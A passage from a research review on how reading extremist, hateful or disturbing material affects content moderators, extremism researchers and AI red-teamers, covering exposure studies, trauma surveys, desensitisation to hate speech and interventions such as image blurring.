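Adjusting for such traits can change the results. For general media use, simple correlations with radical attitudes averaged 0.11, while estimates that controlled for other factors averaged about zero, though the two averages came from different studies. The review rated most of its evidence as low in quality. The effect of the material is easier to isolate in experiments on language models than in research on people, because the researcher decides what the model reads.

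### Coming across the material and looking for it

In an earlier review, Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2018) found that people who actively sought violent radical material seemed to be at higher risk of political violence than those who encountered it passively. This suggests that exposure itself does not do most of the harm. However, only 11 of the 5,182 studies they found were eligible, and they call the link between exposure and extremist attitudes tentative. CREST's *Online radicalisation*, a rapid literature review, also treats people as active participants in their own radicalisation and describes research on the influence of exposure as limited.

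Schumann, Clemmow and colleagues (2024) studied this difference in *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information*, a survey of 1,495 people in the UK. They asked about 14 ways of seeking material that supports or depicts political violence and nine ways of encountering it by accident. They then used a statistical method to sort people into six groups with similar patterns of answers. The table shows each group's average scores on two scales from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more support for violence.

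| Pattern of exposure | Willingness to take radical action | Approval of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.76 | 2.35 |
| Moderate accidental exposure, little seeking | 2.13 | 2.73 |
| High accidental exposure, little seeking | 2.38 | 2.95 |
| Moderate seeking (two groups) | 2.84 and 2.87 | 3.32 and 3.37 |
| High seeking and high accidental exposure | 4.20 | 4.31 |

The two groups with mainly accidental exposure did not differ significantly, although both scored higher than the people with almost none. The largest gap was between them and the small group that reported frequent exposure, both accidental and deliberate. No group sought the material without also encountering it by accident, perhaps because people who look for it spend time in places where it circulates.

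Schumann and colleagues describe an earlier Belgian study that found a similar difference after controlling for other risk factors. People who sought out extremist material more often were four times as likely to commit political violence against people and six times as likely to commit it against property, while those who came across the material by accident more often had only twice the risk.

These results seem to conflict with the larger review, in which passive and active exposure had similar correlations. The rarity of active seeking may explain part of the difference. Among young Belgians, 96.2% had never looked for such material online, whereas about half had encountered it by accident. A behaviour this rare can have only a modest correlation with violence across a whole population, even if the few people who engage in it differ greatly from everyone else.

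As Schumann and colleagues note, the British scores do not show that seeking out the material changed anyone. The scales also measure acceptance of violence more than commitment to an extremist ideology. Many people who oppose every extremist movement might agree with one item, that violence is sometimes necessary against things that are very unjust.

People who search for extremist material do not always sympathize with it. About a quarter of respondents had searched for content about people who had committed political violence, and 13.6% for content made by such people, including manifestos. A historian or a moderator looking up an unfamiliar slogan could give the same survey answers as a recruit. For people who read this material for work, their reason for reading it is probably more informative than the amount they read.

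### Extremism researchers

Researchers who study extremist movements are an obvious test of this idea because they deliberately seek out propaganda and read a great deal of it. But there is very little evidence on whether their views change. Work on these researchers has focused on distress and safety. KCUR (2019) reported that a researcher of jihadist propaganda had found almost nothing written about trauma in his field. VOX-Pol's *Online Extremism and Terrorism Researchers' Security, Safety, and Resilience* draws on interviews with 39 researchers, most of whom studied the far right or violent jihadists. It describes the harms they had experienced and the support they lacked, rather than changes in their political views. No study appears to have measured researchers' views before they began this work and again years later.

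The absence of well-known conversions among researchers is weak evidence that knowledge protects people. Reading critically, comparing sources and discussing the material with colleagues may well protect researchers, and these habits resemble the accuracy judgements in the moderator experiments. But researchers are also a selected group. An article from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, gives examples such as a Sunni Muslim who opposes the Islamic State's violence, a researcher of colour who studies the far right and a feminist who tracks misogynist forums. People like these have strong reasons to reject the material before they start reading it. Anyone who did come to sympathise with a movement might also leave the field and be missing from later interviews.

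Moderators would make better subjects for a study of belief change, because many take the job for the pay and have no particular interest in extremism. A moderation company could survey recruits before they start, randomly assign them to review either political posts or other material such as spam, and survey them again after six months. The surveys would need to measure both belief in specific claims and attitudes to the groups that the posts attack. Random assignment would deal with self-selection, and comparing the two groups would separate the effect of the posts from that of the stress and workplace culture common to both groups.

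## How prolonged exposure affects people's mental health and sensitivity

Researchers know much more about distress among people who review harmful material than about changes in what those people believe. Distress does not imply a change in beliefs, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a moderator can have nightmares about a beheading video without coming to approve of beheadings.

Much of this research measures secondary trauma, meaning symptoms such as intrusive memories and constant alertness in someone who has seen or heard about other people's suffering without being there. Secondary trauma differs from burnout, which is the exhaustion and hopelessness that can follow demanding work of any kind.

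*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a severe case in which a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona with no psychiatric history developed post-traumatic stress disorder after five years as a moderator. Her work exposed her to material showing sexual assaults and child abuse. She had daily panic attacks and vivid nightmares, and was intensely afraid for her son's safety. Most of her symptoms persisted despite therapy and medication. The material had changed how she saw the world and made her more afraid of abusers, but it had not made her more sympathetic to them.

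### How common distress is among moderators

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. This high response rate was an improvement on the anonymous online surveys that the study set out to replicate, since people may volunteer for those because they are suffering.

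The moderators answered a questionnaire about the past week, scored from 0 to 40. Of these moderators, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress, and about a third reached the score associated with clinical depression. The corresponding rates in the earlier work were 34.6% and 47.6%. The moderators averaged 10.7 points, compared with 4.7 in a sample of the general population. Age may explain some of that gap, since the moderators were about 30 on average and 17.2% of students in another survey also had moderate to severe distress.

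Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly (95% interval 0.6 to 8.4). They also scored almost nine points higher for secondary trauma, on a scale from 17 to 85. More exposure may well cause more harm, but these results don't establish this, because the survey asked about content that the moderators themselves found distressing. A moderator who was already struggling would probably report more of it than a colleague with the same queue of posts.

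The survey also cannot show how much distress comes from hate speech. About 77% of the moderators had seen hate speech and 34% had seen child sexual abuse material, but the analysis did not separate their effects. Half of the 89 people who had moved from customer support to moderation said that their wellbeing had improved.

A study that followed moderators over time found less distress. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 new moderators at TaskUs, whose staff took part in the experiments on repeated headlines. All six researchers worked for TaskUs, which also ran the resilience programme they studied. Moderators attended sessions during paid work time and practised skills such as calming themselves under stress. The three surveys covered 18 months, but only 131 people answered all three.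 The table shows their average scores by time in the job.

| Measure | 0–3 months | 5–10 months | 11–16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10–50) | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10–50) | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 |

Secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly, and its average stayed in the low range. The other three scores worsened slightly but significantly between the first stage and the last.

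Savio and colleagues suggest that the programme kept the moderators stable, but they had no control group. TaskUs also screens applicants with a psychological test to identify people who would cope badly, so its moderators may have been unusually resilient from the start. The 180 people who did not reach the third stage had begun with somewhat higher stress, about 21.8 points based on the published averages. Some of them may have left because of the work, while others had joined too late for a third survey. The study is decent evidence that some moderators can do this job for a year without much deterioration, but it provides little evidence about whether the programme is the reason.

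### Extremism researchers

In *Researching Jihadist Propaganda*, Winter (2019) warned that studying such material could cause researchers lasting psychological harm. He described his own experience of this in a news report carried by WHRO (2019), an American public broadcaster. He said scenes of Islamic State atrocities came back to him in everyday life, including at dinner parties and during quiet moments with his family.

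In *Understanding the Trauma-Related Effects of Terrorist Propaganda on Researchers*, Lakomy and Bożek (2023) later asked 95 published terrorism researchers how they had reacted to such propaganda. Of these, 13.6% said it always or often traumatised them, 42.1% said it sometimes did, and 20% said it never had. About 72% had dreamed about it at least once. These are self-reports, not diagnoses, and researchers who had suffered may have been more willing to reply.

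Lakomy and Bożek also ran an experiment in which 15 terrorism researchers watched propaganda and 15 other academics watched ordinary online content. The terrorism researchers' skin conductance, a rough sign of emotional arousal, was less stable. Because the groups differed in both their experience and what they watched, the experiment cannot show which caused the difference.

In interviews for the REASSURE project, published by VOX-Pol, 27 of the 39 researchers reported some harm from their work. Some of it came from people targeting them rather than from the material they read or watched. Nine had received death threats, and one woman found that far-right activists had turned her into a sexualised meme.

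The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether less or more experienced people suffer most. In the interviews, 12 of the 13 people with five years' experience or less reported harm, whereas half of those with at least ten years reported nothing significant. In the survey, nearly all of the 13 people who were often or always traumatised had more than six years' experience. Both results could be right if some badly affected people leave early, which makes veterans look resilient, while harm builds up in others who stay. This is a guess, because neither study followed anyone over time.

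Material other than violent images also caused problems. One doctoral student told the REASSURE interviewers that he could prepare himself for an execution video, but that hours of far-right videos left him apathetic about life. Another, who studied misogynist extremism, began to wonder whether the men she passed on campus belonged to the movement. Three interviewees feared they were losing faith in society.

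Distress can include a change in outlook, so it is not perfectly distinct from a change in belief. But in these cases people moved away from the movements' views. The student on campus had become suspicious of men who might be misogynists, but had not started to share misogynists' view of women.

### AI red-teamers

Red-teamers try to make AI models produce harmful output so that developers can fix the weaknesses. They read a lot of the same kinds of material as moderators, but they also have to write some of it. For example, a red-teamer might spend a morning imitating a white supremacist to test whether a model will write racist propaganda. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that writing such material adds a risk of moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow from acting against one's own morals.

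Pendse and colleagues cite interviews by Zhang and others in which red-teamers described guilt, bad sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. The red-teamers felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this distress. Pendse and colleagues point to an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew the character was not real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when the character communicated only by text.

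None of this shows how common the problem is. Pendse and colleagues collected no data of their own, and they note that red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. A proper estimate would need a survey like the one of 160 moderators, which confidentiality agreements may make difficult.

Their comparison with actors is the most relevant to whether red-teamers adopt the views they imitate. They cite cases of performers who began to mistake a character's thoughts for their own or unintentionally took on parts of the character's identity. Language models also change most when they learn to write harmful replies in their own voice, but the resemblance may be superficial. No one seems to have tested whether red-teamers' opinions move towards those of the people they imitate.

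### Desensitisation and prejudice

Some people who see disturbing material every day eventually stop reacting to it, which psychologists call desensitisation. This can protect a person from distress, and 14 of the REASSURE interviewees said they had become used to graphic brutality. But it might also make hostility to a group seem more acceptable, even to someone who has never accepted an argument for it.

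*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two nationally representative surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with 76. According to ISRA's summary of the research, *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, the first survey was of adults and the second of adolescents. In both surveys, people who encountered hate speech more often were less sensitive to it, and people who were less sensitive to it were more prejudiced.

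In a laboratory experiment reported by International Business Times, Polish students read five pages from discussion forums, supposedly to judge their design and readability. Those who saw hate speech became less sensitive to it and less willing to accept members of minorities in their close surroundings.

The proposed chain has two links, and its strength is their product:

indirect effect = a × b

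Here *a* is the change in sensitivity that comes with more exposure, and *b* is the change in prejudice that comes with more sensitivity among people with the same exposure. With invented values of −0.3 for *a* and −0.4 for *b*, the product is +0.12, so more exposure goes with more prejudice through lower sensitivity.

The experiment supports the link from exposure to lower sensitivity, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw the hate speech. It does not settle whether lower sensitivity increases prejudice, because they did not assign how sensitive students were, and someone who already disliked a minority would probably find insults against it less offensive. The surveys randomly assigned neither exposure nor sensitivity, so they do not settle either link.

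The experiment is also too small to give a reliable estimate of the effect's size. With *n* people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

With 38 people in each group, the difference is 0.64 standard deviations, which is a large effect for reading a few web pages. Studies this small tend to find a significant difference only when chance has exaggerated it. The pooled effect in the experiments on political and extremist media was only 0.08, although they measured radical attitudes rather than prejudice.

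A later study by members of the same group had similar results. In *Media of Contempt*, Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020) asked 1,060 Polish adults where they got their information and surveyed 628 of them again six months later. Frequent users of social media expressed more prejudice against Muslims than people who relied on traditional media, and they thought anti-Muslim hate speech was more normal. The researchers measured both only in the second survey, so people who were already prejudiced may have preferred social media from the beginning.

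In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023) used brain imaging and found weaker responses related to understanding other people's pain after exposure to hate speech. PsyPost (2023) notes that the participants were few, young, and similar in politics and education.

This research is closer to testing whether people adopt values than the work on repeated headlines is, because willingness to live next to members of a minority is an attitude. It offers reasonable evidence that hate speech can shift that attitude a little, at least briefly, but much weaker evidence that reading hate speech at work for years makes people prejudiced, since none of the participants took part as moderators or researchers.

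### Whether numbness changes what people count as harmful

Prolonged exposure to hate speech probably makes ordinary readers less sensitive to it. In the 2018 surveys, people who encountered hate speech often were less likely to regard it as offensive and abusive, although the direction of cause is uncertain. Language models trained on 4chan posts, by contrast, got better at detecting toxic text. The two results measure different things, since a person can recognise a slur and no longer be bothered by it.

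That difference matters for moderators. A moderator who has become numb could still apply a rule that bans a list of slurs, but might let more posts through under a rule against "dehumanising" comparisons, which leaves more to judgement. None of the studies of moderators described here tested this.

Ordinary quality checks might also miss a growing tolerance for toxic material. The auditors who checked decisions at the Phoenix site watched much of the same material as the moderators. If both groups became more tolerant, accuracy scores would stay the same. A company could check for this by slipping the same set of posts into moderators' queues in their first week and again a year later, then comparing both sets of decisions with labels that outside experts set in advance.

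### Blurring, exposure limits and support

Facebook lets moderators blur images or turn them grey to reduce their impact. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. They randomly assigned 309 people to see 32 images, most of them disturbing, either blurred, in grey or unchanged, and had them judge the images against Facebook's rules. Afterwards, the participants read dull science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind.

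Neither method helped. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and the differences in unwanted memories could be due to chance. For negative mood, the results were about 20 times as likely if the methods had no effect as if they had one. People who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the hidden details, which may partly explain the results.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose how to view the images. The 110 who chose to see them blurred or in grey had about as many unwanted memories as the others and found those memories more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people chose these options. Yet two-thirds of those who picked grey said it had softened the images. So a company that only asked its moderators whether the tool worked would get a misleading answer.

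Few of these participants had moderated content before, and they saw only a few dozen images. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier trial with working moderators, who spent two weeks on unmodified images and then two weeks on modified ones. Grey images improved positive mood among 76 moderators, while blurring, which people found frustrating, reduced it among 37. Neither changed negative mood. Everyone saw the unmodified images first, so expectations may explain the improvement. In another earlier study, people role-playing as moderators felt better when they could adjust the blur on each image with a slider, so control may matter more than the blur itself.

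Blurring is of limited use for extremist material because it makes text such as manifestos unreadable. The REASSURE interviewees who studied the far right dealt more often with hateful stories and arguments than with gore.

Support services have mixed results. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used them had less secondary trauma, but their general distress and wellbeing did not differ significantly from those of other moderators. Distressed people are probably more likely to seek help, which could hide a benefit. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed on every measure, whether or not they used the services. About 61% said the service made them feel heard or valued, which has some value even if it doesn't reduce symptoms.

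Savio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to help moderators by showing them cute or awe-inspiring pictures and videos during breaks. Those with more than two years' experience instead reported higher stress. The researchers suspected that long exposure had left these moderators too worn out for something so superficial to help.

There is even less evidence that individual coping habits work. Researchers in the REASSURE interviews watched videos on small screens, turned down the sound, kept fixed hours or, in one case, put on a lab coat and took it off at the end of the day. Of the 61 terrorism researchers in Lakomy and Bożek's survey who deliberately used a coping method, 22 were satisfied with how well it worked and 26 were dissatisfied. Pendse and colleagues recommend that red-teamers borrow actors' exercises for leaving a role, such as talking through how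 it felt to play it, but they don't report testing this with red-teamers.

Limiting exposure is the most obvious protection, but the evidence for it is still only correlational. If the link is causal, ending daily exposure would help most, because moderators who saw distressing content weekly or monthly scored about the same as those who saw it less often. A company could test this without denying anyone help by randomly splitting its moderators into two groups, moving one group first to a rota with fewer days of distressing material, and comparing the two before the second group switches.
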